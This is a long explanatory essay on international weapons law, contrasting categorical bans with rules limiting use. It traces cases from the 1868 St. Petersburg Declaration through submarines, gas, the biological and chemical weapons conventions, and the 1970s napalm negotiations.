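# When states ban a weapon or technology outright and when they only regulate its use

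## What counts as banning a weapon

International law limits weapons in two main ways. Some treaties ban the states that join them from having a whole class of weapon, such as antipersonnel mines, but only a few classes are banned this way. The law allows most other weapons, such as submarines and napalm, but limits how armed forces may use them. States have negotiated over particular weapons since at least 1868, when the St. Petersburg Declaration outlawed small exploding projectiles.

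States' choices about which weapons to ban can be hard to explain. A 1995 treaty forbids armed forces to use lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, but they may use a laser that burns the same soldiers to death if the attack obeys the other rules of war. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on the law and security website Just Security, calls this an apparent anomaly and asks whether it is really better to be dead than blind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had defended the ban by arguing that blinded people can hardly work or live independently and that no prosthesis replaces sight. The post answers that many blind people live full lives and that medicine is starting to restore vision. It concludes that states should stop outlawing particular technologies and regulate the effects of weapons instead.

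### Bans and limits on use

A categorical ban forbids a whole class of weapon or technology to those bound by it, whatever the target or circumstances. A use-based regime leaves a weapon lawful but limits where, when, how or against whom armed forces may use it.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols each deal with one kind of weapon, contains both categorical bans and rules that only regulate use. The ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004) includes the texts. Protocol I, a single sentence, forbids the use of any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. It is a categorical ban because it makes no exception for a fortified target or a desperate defense.

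Protocol III regulates the use of incendiary weapons, such as napalm and flamethrowers, but does not ban them. Its first rule says "It is prohibited in all circumstances" to attack civilians with these weapons, but attacking civilians is already unlawful with any weapon. The other rules add restrictions on attacking military targets located among civilians. Forces may not attack such a target with incendiaries dropped from the air. They may use ground-launched ones only if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions. Soldiers in an open field, away from any town or camp, remain a lawful target for napalm.

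Some instruments ban certain weapons and regulate others. Amended Protocol II, which covers landmines and booby-traps, forbids antipersonnel mines that ordinary mine detectors cannot find. It allows other antipersonnel mines under certain conditions. For example, troops may lay long-lived mines only inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. They must clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless they hand it over to forces that accept the same duties.

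### The acts a treaty forbids

Besides using a weapon, a state can develop, build, store or sell it, or help an ally that does any of these. Treaties vary widely in how many of these acts they cover. The table compares four CCW protocols with two later treaties, the 1997 Mine Ban Convention and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are weapons that scatter many small explosive charges over an area. The Mine Ban Convention's formal title begins *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed the text of the 2008 treaty for Parliament as *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010).

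| Instrument | Use | Transfer | Development and production | Stockpiling | Assisting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW Protocol I (undetectable fragments) | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| CCW Amended Protocol II (mines, booby-traps) | Forbidden for some types, restricted for the rest | Forbidden for mines whose use is forbidden, restricted for the rest | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
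| CCW Protocol III (incendiary weapons) | Restricted by target and place | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| CCW Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mine Ban Convention | Forbidden | Forbidden, except for destruction or training | Forbidden | Forbidden, except a minimum for training | Forbidden |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Forbidden | Forbidden, except for destruction, training or countermeasures | Forbidden | Forbidden, except a minimum for training or countermeasures | Forbidden |

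Protocol IV, which most people mean by the ban on blinding lasers, covers two of the six acts. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group on security and technology, points out that the protocol does not prevent states from developing or stockpiling the weapon. A party could also manufacture one without breaking the protocol. By contrast, parties to the Mine Ban Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, and each must destroy its existing stock within four years of becoming bound. The cluster munitions treaty allows eight years, with extensions.

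The two later treaties also apply in peacetime, whereas the CCW's rules apply only in armed conflict. At first, they covered only wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended the older protocols to civil wars for states that accept it, but expressly excluded riots and similar disturbances.

Bans vary in how much they prohibit. Protocol IV is still a categorical ban, because it rules out using the whole class of weapon against any target, but it prohibits far fewer activities than the Mine Ban Convention.

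A ban's scope also depends on how its drafters define the banned class of weapons. Protocol IV covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses, whether as their sole combat function or as one of several. Permanent blindness means an irreversible loss that leaves sight worse than 20/200 in both eyes. At 20/200, a person must stand 20 feet from something that normal eyes can read at 200 feet. The protocol exempts blinding as a side effect of other military lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment, and armed forces need only take precautions with them. Wording that keeps a related and valued technology outside a ban is called a carve-out.

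The cluster munitions treaty does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it holds fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature. A single word can also change which weapons a treaty covers. Amended Protocol II defines an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person is present or touches it. The Mine Ban Convention drops "primarily", which makes it harder to argue that a mine with a second purpose falls outside the definition.

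### Rules that apply to every weapon

A weapon that no treaty names is still subject to the general law of war. Two of its principles matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians. A soldier can violate it with any weapon, for instance by firing a rifle into a crowd of civilians. An antipersonnel mine raises a different problem because the victim sets it off. The troops who lay it cannot control whether that victim is a soldier or a child, and it may explode years after the war has ended.

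The principle of unnecessary suffering protects combatants by prohibiting weapons that injure them more than the military purpose requires. Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect are the clearest example. Such a fragment disables a soldier no faster than a steel one, but surgeons cannot find it, so it adds suffering without any military advantage.

Both principles apply even if a state has not agreed to a treaty about the weapon. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) describes the principles of the law of war as rules that states have accepted in advance for every weapon, however new. The International Court of Justice took this view of nuclear weapons in 1996, noting that their newness was no argument against applying the law to them. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires parties that study, develop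 or acquire a new weapon to check whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The guest post at Just Security argues that conscientious respect for the principles could make most special treaties unnecessary, and that bans can push armies toward worse methods. It gives the example of American tanks fitted with plows that buried Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches in 1991, which was lawful, although using tear gas to drive them out would not have been. The example has some force, but it assumes that an army would use the gas in place of lethal weapons, and not to drive soldiers into the open and shoot them.

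The main difficulty with relying on principles is that they settle little. Watts finds that their vagueness has greatly limited their effect on weapons. A declaration drafted in Brussels in 1874 condemned arms "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which suggests judging a weapon by its designer's intention. The English version of the 1899 Hague rules has "of a nature to cause", which suggests judging it by its actual effects. At a meeting of government experts in the 1970s, some objected to the whole phrase because, in their view, all suffering in war is unnecessary. Two governments can therefore apply the same principle to the same laser in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. A specific ban removes that disagreement for the states that join, but it fixes a judgment that later technology may make outdated.

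The principle of unnecessary suffering also helps explain why blinding lasers are banned but lethal ones are not. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, notes that the case for the 1995 ban focused on this principle. The test compares an injury with its military purpose, not with other injuries. A soldier who cannot see for the length of a battle is already out of it, so permanent blindness adds no military advantage. Killing an enemy who is still fighting does serve a purpose the law accepts, which makes the rule coherent.

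### How the CCW works

States have negotiated many of these rules through the CCW, and its design has shaped what they could agree on. The main treaty is a framework of general provisions, such as how states join and how they add new protocols, while the protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A state joining the CCW must accept at least two protocols of its choice, so membership varies by protocol. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, of which 109 had accepted Protocol IV and 106 Amended Protocol II. By November 2026 it had 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

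Any party can propose a protocol on a new kind of weapon. If a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, the UN must call a conference open to all states. A conference is therefore fairly easy to convene, but agreeing on a text is harder because the conference must adopt any new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". According to the historical note in lagen.nu's *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), states adopted the convention and its first three protocols by consensus. They have kept to that practice.

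Under the consensus rule, a conference adopts a text only if no participating state objects, so any one state can block it. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), by two UN disarmament officials, stresses that consensus is not the same as unanimity. A government can let a text through while disliking parts of it, and can later decline to join the treaty it helped to adopt. The paper credits the rule with helping to bring militarily significant states into the CCW, but the rule also lets those states, or any others, stop the work. In discussing a different UN forum, the paper adds that the extent of opposition can be hard to see, because several governments may stay silent and let another object for them.

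States can use the power to block against procedural decisions as well as treaty proposals. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the CCW's annual meeting had to proceed informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Two years later, a majority of members supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

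States that want a ban can negotiate a treaty outside the existing forum, in a stand-alone process that allows voting. The Mine Ban Convention came about this way. Ebo and Prizeman recount that the rules for its final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, let a two-thirds majority decide when consensus was impossible. A state that opposed the treaty could not block it on its own, but it could decline to join.

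### Adoption, membership and compliance

A ban can be judged by whether states have adopted it, whether the main military powers have joined it, and whether armed forces obey it. It can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another.

States can adopt a treaty banning a weapon without binding the countries that have it. They adopted the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, but none of the nuclear-armed powers took part in the negotiations, and the treaty bound none of them. The United States has likewise stayed out of both the mine and the cluster munitions treaties. Even states that support a treaty may not join it right away. The cluster munitions text dates from May 2008, and Britain, a supporter, had still not ratified it when the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed it in February 2010.

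Compliance is the hardest of the three to judge. Watts judges that some rules agreed in peacetime later proved wholly inadequate in war. For other rules, there is little evidence. Protocol IV does not provide for inspections or require states to declare stocks, and keeping blinding lasers in storage would not violate it anyway. A breach would become known only if someone used or transferred one and another party found out.

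## Early attempts to ban new weapons, 1868–1936

The modern record of weapons bans begins with an exploding bullet that Russian military engineers designed in 1863 to blow up ammunition wagons. The first version exploded when it hit something hard, but by 1867 they had one that also exploded in soft targets, such as a human body. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian government did not want to use the new version or let another country gain an advantage from it, so it proposed an international ban.

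### Explosive bullets

When delegates met in St. Petersburg in the autumn of 1868, Russia at first hoped to keep explosive bullets for use against wagons. That exception would have relied on soldiers to pick the right cartridge in battle, and the conference chose a complete ban instead. The parties renounced the use of any explosive or inflammable projectile "of a weight below 400 grammes". The weight limit separated rifle bullets from artillery shells, so armies kept their explosive shells.

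The states that accepted the ban gave up little. An ordinary bullet already disabled most soldiers it hit, and an explosion inside the wound added suffering but hardly any military advantage. Some experts expected more of the weapon, and the inventor of the British version thought every army would inevitably adopt it. But no army had built its tactics around it. John Ardagh, a British general who opposed most later proposals of this kind, gave that as the reason the ban had lasted.

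Prussia wanted the conference to cover other weapons too, but Britain resisted because its small army depended on better technology to match larger ones. The delegates compromised on a narrow ban with a broad preamble. The preamble, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, states that the only legitimate object in war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy", and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve this. Weapons that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, therefore go too far. The principle of unnecessary suffering grew out of this passage.

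The declaration applied only in wars between its parties, and it stopped applying if a non-party joined either side. European armies could still fire explosive bullets at people in Asia and Africa whose rulers had not signed. *‘Explosive Missals’* (2014), a history of the early conferences, argues that Britain wanted to avoid restrictions on advanced technology in its imperial wars, and that accounts of the declaration as a humanitarian agreement miss this. The exclusion weakens the humanitarian interpretation, though governments may still have wanted to spare their own soldiers such wounds.

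### Expanding bullets

Thirty-one years later, another Russian tsar called a peace conference at The Hague. The 26 states that attended in 1899 could not agree to limit armies or military budgets, but they adopted three declarations, on expanding bullets, explosives dropped from balloons, and shells that spread gas.

The bullets caused the sharpest dispute. British arsenals, including one at Dum Dum in India, made bullets with a hard jacket that left the lead tip exposed. The lead flattened in the body and tore a wider wound. Veterans of a campaign in India had complained that the army's new, narrower bullets did not stop a determined attacker. Ardagh told the conference that a wounded "civilized" soldier would lie down and wait for a stretcher, while a "fanatical barbarian" would keep charging. The Russian delegate rejected the distinction.

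Finabel (2026) points out that the British bullets were a return to earlier practice. Until the mid-nineteenth century, armies fired soft lead bullets that also expanded on impact. Most armies had since adopted hard-jacketed bullets, so a ban on expansion required almost nothing of them. The ban mainly affected Britain, which was outvoted.

Historians disagree about why Britain first opposed the declaration. Watts accepts the colonial argument, and suggests that Britain could join in 1907 because the declaration did not cover colonial wars. But it had never covered them, which makes the original opposition hard to explain on those grounds. *‘Explosive Missals’* argues that Britain wanted to keep the option of using the bullets in Europe. Ardagh's papers support this reading. He wrote that he would have accepted the ban but for a doubt about whether the standard British bullet was adequate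 "for even civilized warfare". The United States never joined the declaration.

### From banning aircraft to limiting their targets

The declaration on balloons was easier to accept. It barred the parties for five years from bombing or shooting at an enemy from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature". Delegates could not tell how the technology would develop, and a short ban let them reconsider. France, Germany, Japan and Russia ratified the declaration, but Britain did not.

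By the time the ban expired in September 1905, the Wright brothers had flown. The second Hague conference renewed it in 1907 until the close of a third conference, but support had shifted. Britain and the United States ratified the renewal, while France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* attributes the new caution to progress in flight between the two conferences. States had been willing to give up a weapon they did not expect to need. The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is still formally in force, though it has had no practical effect.

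The same conference also adopted a more lasting rule on air attacks. The Hague rules on land warfare already forbade armies to bombard undefended towns, and delegates added the words "by whatever means" to cover attacks from the air. This restricted what aircraft could attack but left the aircraft themselves lawful.

Civilian flight strengthened the case for regulating how aircraft were used in war rather than banning them. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the British delegate Arthur Balfour noted that aircraft, unlike submarines, had significant commercial uses. He thought it impossible to limit commercial aircraft when many people expected flight to transform the economy. A commission of jurists then drafted the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, which regulated use. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015) describes the rules as allowing bombing only against military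 objectives and prohibiting it as a means of terrorizing civilians. No state ratified the rules, although the League of Nations often cited them as a statement of existing law.

The draft also weakened the 1868 ban by permitting the use of explosive bullets "by or against aircraft", even for parties to the St. Petersburg Declaration. Explosive bullets were useful for bringing down aircraft, whereas an ordinary bullet was enough to disable a soldier.

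At the start of the Second World War, the belligerents tried to avoid bombing cities. Crootof dates the end of that restraint to the German attack on Warsaw in September 1939. Britain and eventually the United States then targeted civilian population centers as part of their strategy.

### The campaign to abolish the submarine

Submarines came closer than aircraft to a permanent, categorical ban, and attempts to ban them lasted almost four decades. Russia proposed a ban at The Hague in 1899, when the vessel was still largely untried. Ten states would accept it with reservations, and five of those, including Britain and Germany, would do so only if every other state agreed. Nine voted against it. Mallison, in *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*, shows that the smaller naval powers mostly saw the submarine as a cheap means of defense, and the Dutch delegate called it "the weapon of the weak".

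During the First World War, German submarines brought Britain close to defeat by sinking the merchant ships that supplied it. The peace treaties then prohibited Germany and its allies from acquiring any submarine, "even for commercial purposes". This was an outright ban, but the victors had imposed it on the losers. Britain agreed to drop it for Germany in 1935.

At Washington in December 1921, Britain asked the other major naval powers to accept the same rule for themselves. Lord Lee, the head of the British Admiralty, said that submarines had sunk over 12 million tons of merchant shipping and killed 20,000 noncombatants. He offered to scrap Britain's fleet of 100 submarines, the world's largest, if the others scrapped theirs. In *Humanitarian Calculus*, the historian Kempf identifies a separate justification for weapons bans in this period, based on the threat to global systems such as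 shipping lines. Lee's speech fits it well. His case did not rest on unnecessary suffering, since a torpedo harms a sailor no more cruelly than a shell does.

Lee also argued that submarines were of little use for defense because they had failed against warships and troop transports. But he conceded in the same speech that Britain had needed an average of 3,000 surface craft to deal with nine or ten German submarines at a time in the Atlantic approaches. This gave countries with small navies a strong reason to buy submarines.

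At the Washington Conference, France was the most open about wanting to keep submarines. It had accepted a low limit on battleships and now wanted 90,000 tons of submarines, about three times what it had. Its delegate Albert Sarraut argued that Germany's use of submarines was "reason for condemning" the belligerent, not the vessel. Italy and Japan also wanted to keep theirs. The American delegation had received some 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for restraints on submarines and 4,000 favoring their free use, but the US Navy was thinking about future enemies. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* quotes a paper by Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, who expected submarines to be most valuable against "the two island empires", Britain and Japan. The conference could not agree to abolish submarines or to limit their total tonnage.

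Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, proposed rules of use instead. A submarine would have to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and could not destroy the ship until the people aboard were safe. If it could not follow these rules, it had to let the ship go. Anyone who broke them could face trial as if for piracy. All five powers approved the text, but France did not ratify it and it never took effect. The American admiral William Pratt, who had advised the delegation, predicted that the rules would not work. He compared them to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, because they imposed limits that most nations would not want in wartime.

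The United States changed its position in 1927 to favor abolishing submarines, and it supported Britain at the London naval conference of 1930. Secretary of State Henry Stimson argued that any country with submarines would face a "perhaps irresistible temptation" to use them in the most effective way, whatever the rules. France again refused, and Japan said it needed submarines to guard its scattered islands. The conference instead limited the size and guns of submarines and adopted a version of Root's rules.

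### The London Protocol in wartime

Most of the 1930 treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, so governments restated the rules on merchant ships in a separate agreement, the London Protocol. A warship or submarine could not sink a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Germany was one of the states bound by the protocol. Hoffman puts their number at 48 in *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare*.

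A surface cruiser could obey these rules by approaching openly, putting a search party aboard the merchant ship, and either taking off its crew or sending it to port. A submarine had no room for the crew and few sailors to spare, and to give a warning it had to surface, where even a merchant ship could be dangerous. In the First World War Charles Fryatt, a British merchant captain, tried to ram a German submarine that had ordered his ship to surrender, and the Germans later executed him for it. The 1922 naval treaty let states strengthen merchant ships' decks in peacetime so that they could carry guns in war. The protocol thus required submarines to give up concealment, their main protection, just as merchant ships were becoming better able to fight back.

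The rules on submarine warfare collapsed almost immediately in the Second World War. Watts finds that no major naval power followed them, while Crootof says that only Japan did. The American delegation had declared in 1921 that the United States "would never desire its Navy to undertake unlimited submarine warfare", but the navy ordered it against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the protocol. But it did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships without warning. The protocol remains in force, and the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* notes that states have made no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since the interwar period.

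### Gas, from The Hague to Geneva

In the third declaration of 1899, the parties agreed not to use projectiles that have "for their sole purpose the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (Putney, *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*). No army had yet used such a weapon on a large scale. The United States refused to sign, and its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, explained why.

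Mahan objected first that no one had properly tested a gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would cause more suffering than a military purpose required. It might turn out to be more merciful than the weapons they already allowed. He also saw no logic in letting navies torpedo a battleship at midnight and leave hundreds of sailors to drown while forbidding armies to choke men with gas. Finally, he said that people had always called new weapons barbarous and had "nevertheless eventually" adopted them. Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow supports this last point. As Duerr (2025) notes, it failed because armies found the weapon too effective to give up.

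Mahan's argument is strong against anyone who claims to know in advance that a weapon is inhumane, but it is a weaker reason to wait for evidence. The balloon ban had just shown that states give up untested weapons more readily than proven ones, so waiting could lose the chance of agreement. A temporary ban on gas would have met much of his concern.

In April 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders on the ground near Ypres. The 1899 declaration did not cover this because the cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides soon fired gas shells as well, despite the declaration.

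The five powers at Washington tried again to ban gas, in the treaty that contained Root's submarine rules. France declined to ratify the treaty because of the submarine rules, so the gas ban failed too. In 1925 states agreed on a separate text, the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It dropped the reference to projectiles, closing the gap that Germany had used in 1915.

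The protocol did not ban stockpiling, and many states signed it "with hefty reservations", as the legal scholar Lena Trabucco writes for the Hoover Institution. France, Britain and the Soviet Union, among others, declared that it bound them only toward other parties, and would stop binding them toward an enemy that used gas first or whose allies did. For these states the protocol banned only first use. They could lawfully make and store gas and use it in retaliation, and the threat of retaliation became the main means of enforcement. A treaty banning the possession of biological weapons followed in 1972, and one for chemical weapons in 1993.

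The 1925 Geneva Protocol was enforced by the threat of retaliation, which did not protect a country that could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both were parties to the protocol. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held large stocks of gas, and neither used it against the other's army.

### Targets that older weapons could not reach

By 1936, the proposals that had met the most resistance were those to ban weapons that could reach targets a state could not otherwise attack. Submarines could sink merchant ships that a stronger fleet was protecting, and bombers could strike factories far behind an army that still held its front. Explosive and expanding bullets, by contrast, wounded soldiers whom an ordinary rifle could already hit. Weaker navies had the most to lose from a submarine ban, so appeals to humanity from the strongest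 navy made little impression on them.

The same advantage made limits on use fragile. The London Protocol left submarines lawful but protected merchant ships, the targets that made submarines worth having. Stimson and Pratt had both seen this difficulty before the protocol existed. A rule protecting a minor target might have held, but this one required a country at war to give up what could be its best chance of winning.

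Gas complicates the lesson, because it too could reach men whom bullets could not, such as soldiers sheltering in trenches. But an army could protect itself fairly well with masks and could retaliate with gas of its own, whereas Britain had needed thousands of ships to defend against a handful of submarines. Access to a new target therefore seems to have mattered most when the defender had no cheap protection and could not deter the attack by threatening the same in return. Ethiopia had neither masks for its troops nor gas to fire back, and the ban on gas failed there as well.

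## Biological weapons banned, napalm and mines restricted, 1969–1980

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of both poison gas and biological weapons, and diplomats kept linking the two after the Second World War. In 1969 some governments began to separate them. Within a few years, most of the major powers had agreed not to possess biological weapons, but they could lawfully stockpile gas until the 1990s. In the 1970s states also negotiated over napalm, landmines and other conventional weapons. They banned one weapon that hardly anyone had used and only limited the use of incendiaries and mines.

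### Separating germs from gas

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and its allies replied in September with a draft that also covered chemical weapons, and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* weapons, American diplomats pointed out that armies had used gas in modern war and that many states kept it to deter or answer a gas attack. Those states would not give it up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Few governments relied on biological weapons for deterrence or retaliation.

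On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological warfare unconditionally. He renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. He ordered the military to plan the disposal of its biological stocks and confined further work to defenses such as immunization. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce.

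Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and disease is a poor battlefield weapon because symptoms take days to appear and some infections can spread to the attacker's own troops.

The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to 0. France abstained because it considered the international controls inadequate and feared that the treaty might weaken the 1925 ban on gas. China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, called the treaty a "sham" because it did not cover chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

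### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

Laboratories need dangerous germs to study diseases and make vaccines, so the drafters could not ban the germs outright. Article I instead forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. This kind of rule, called a general-purpose criterion, bans a dual-use technology except for listed peaceful or protective purposes.

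Botulinum toxin shows how the criterion works. It is one of the most poisonous substances known, and kills by paralyzing the muscles used for breathing. Doctors also inject a few billionths of a gram of it to relax muscles in spasm, so a hospital's supply is lawful. A defense laboratory might justify a larger amount of the same toxin to test an antitoxin, since protection is also a permitted purpose. But a government that kept several kilograms of it would have far more than all the world's patients could use, and no peaceful reason to hold it.

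Article I treats delivery systems more strictly than the agents themselves. It bans weapons and equipment designed to spread an agent "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", so a bomb built to spread botulinum toxin is unlawful even if a state has only one.

Because the criterion is based on purpose, it does not go out of date as a list of forbidden germs would. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", including any that chemists learn to synthesize. But outsiders cannot observe a purpose directly. A laboratory that wants to protect soldiers from an airborne toxin may need to study how the toxin spreads through the air, and the same experiments would help someone design a weapon. Outsiders can infer the purpose from the quantity held only when the stock is very large.

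Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited. But many states had reserved the right to retaliate when they joined the protocol, so in 1996 the convention's parties affirmed that any hostile use would also violate Article I.

### The secret Soviet programme

Parties had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful uses, but the treaty provided no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could consult the other government or complain to the UN Security Council, which could investigate. The Soviet Union, a permanent member of the council, could veto any investigation.

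The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it violated the treaty. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that developed biological weapons. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. The United States questioned this account in 1980 but had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

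The lack of inspection probably helped states agree on the treaty quickly, since no government had to open its laboratories to foreigners, but it also made cheating easy. In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a verification agreement. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that its measures would not catch violators and would put commercial and defense secrets at risk.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

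The 1972 treaty committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and two decades later they reached agreement on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which reused the general-purpose criterion. The convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, the gas Germany released at Ypres, also disinfects drinking water, so the convention allows a waterworks to store tons of it while banning its use in shells.

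According to Watts, the convention went beyond the 1925 protocol by forbidding states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It also ended the right to retaliate with gas, which many states had reserved. Parties must destroy their existing weapons and the plants that made them, and must admit inspectors. Watts writes that inspection became feasible because tension between the United States and the Soviet Union eased. Iraq's use of gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s had also given governments a new reason to act.

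A new body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out the inspections. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Trabucco argues that such monitoring helped turn the ban into a taboo. Political will explains only part of the contrast with biological weapons. An army needs tons of a chemical agent and large plants to make it, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single sample. Inspectors would therefore find a biological weapons programme much harder to detect.

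### Napalm from the 1930s to Vietnam

States had come close to banning incendiary weapons before napalm existed. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, Britain proposed a ban on using, producing or stockpiling them, including flamethrowers. Watts reports that the states present apparently all supported the idea, but the proposal failed along with the conference.

American scientists developed napalm, a sticky gel made from gasoline, during the Second World War. In March 1945 incendiary bombs burned half of Tokyo and killed more than 100,000 people. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Overdue Review* (2017), American and allied forces dropped about 32,000 tons of napalm in Korea, and American and South Vietnamese forces dropped about 388,000 tons in Indochina between 1963 and 1973. In Vietnam, they used it mainly to reach caves and trenches and to burn off forest, and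 it killed and injured villagers who lived nearby. American forces had once used fire to destroy cities, but they now relied on it in ordinary ground combat, so they would lose much more from a ban than they would have in the 1930s.

The war also turned public opinion against napalm. American magazines published detailed accounts of burned children in January 1967, and in 1972 Nick Ut photographed a badly burned nine-year-old girl running from an attack. That November the UN General Assembly passed a resolution deploring the use of napalm and other incendiaries "in all armed conflicts". Such resolutions do not bind states, so a binding rule still required a treaty.

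### The conferences at Lucerne and Lugano

From 1974 to 1977, governments met in Geneva to update the law of war, and a committee there discussed conventional weapons. The ICRC convened government experts at Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976 to study the technical questions. The rules of the Lucerne meeting forbade any vote or recommendation. According to Watts, the United States and some other countries would not have taken part without such a guarantee.

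Sweden led the campaign for a ban. Its delegate Hans Blix made the case in March 1974, as the Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978) show. He wanted to ban only the use of napalm, because anyone could make it from gasoline and a kind of soap, and no treaty could eliminate those ingredients. He argued that violations of a ban on use would be visible in almost any war, and that fear of retaliation would discourage them. He also thought banning all use was safer than limiting particular uses, because such limits would "constantly be subject to strain". He saw no reason to spare only civilians from such injuries, since the ban on expanding bullets had protected soldiers.

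The difficulty of verification does not explain the lack of a ban on napalm, and it explains even less why states refused to ban its use. Blix was right that a ban on production would have been nearly impossible to verify, but states had accepted the same weakness in the Biological Weapons Convention two years earlier. A general-purpose criterion could also have covered napalm's ingredients.

Canada objected that governments had no agreed standard for measuring unnecessary suffering. West Germany warned that bans on specific weapons might lead armies to adopt crueler ones. Australia argued that an agreement that the major powers and arms producers rejected would be "no more than an empty moral gesture".

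By 1976 states had put forward four main proposals on incendiaries:

| Sponsors | Near civilians | Against soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and about twenty other states | No use of any incendiary | No use of any incendiary |
| Sweden alone, as a compromise | No use of flame munitions, including napalm and white phosphorus | The same ban |
| Norway, also as a compromise | Stricter limits than the general law of war | No use of any incendiary against people |
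| Netherlands, Australia and Denmark | No air attacks with napalm and similar munitions in populated areas outside the combat zone | No specific limit |

The military case against a ban was that fire could reach enemies whom other weapons could not. Watts notes that flamethrowers and similar weapons work around corners and through narrow openings, which makes them effective against determined defenders in bunkers and caves. Aircraft also dropped napalm on enemy troops close to friendly ones, a task called close air support.

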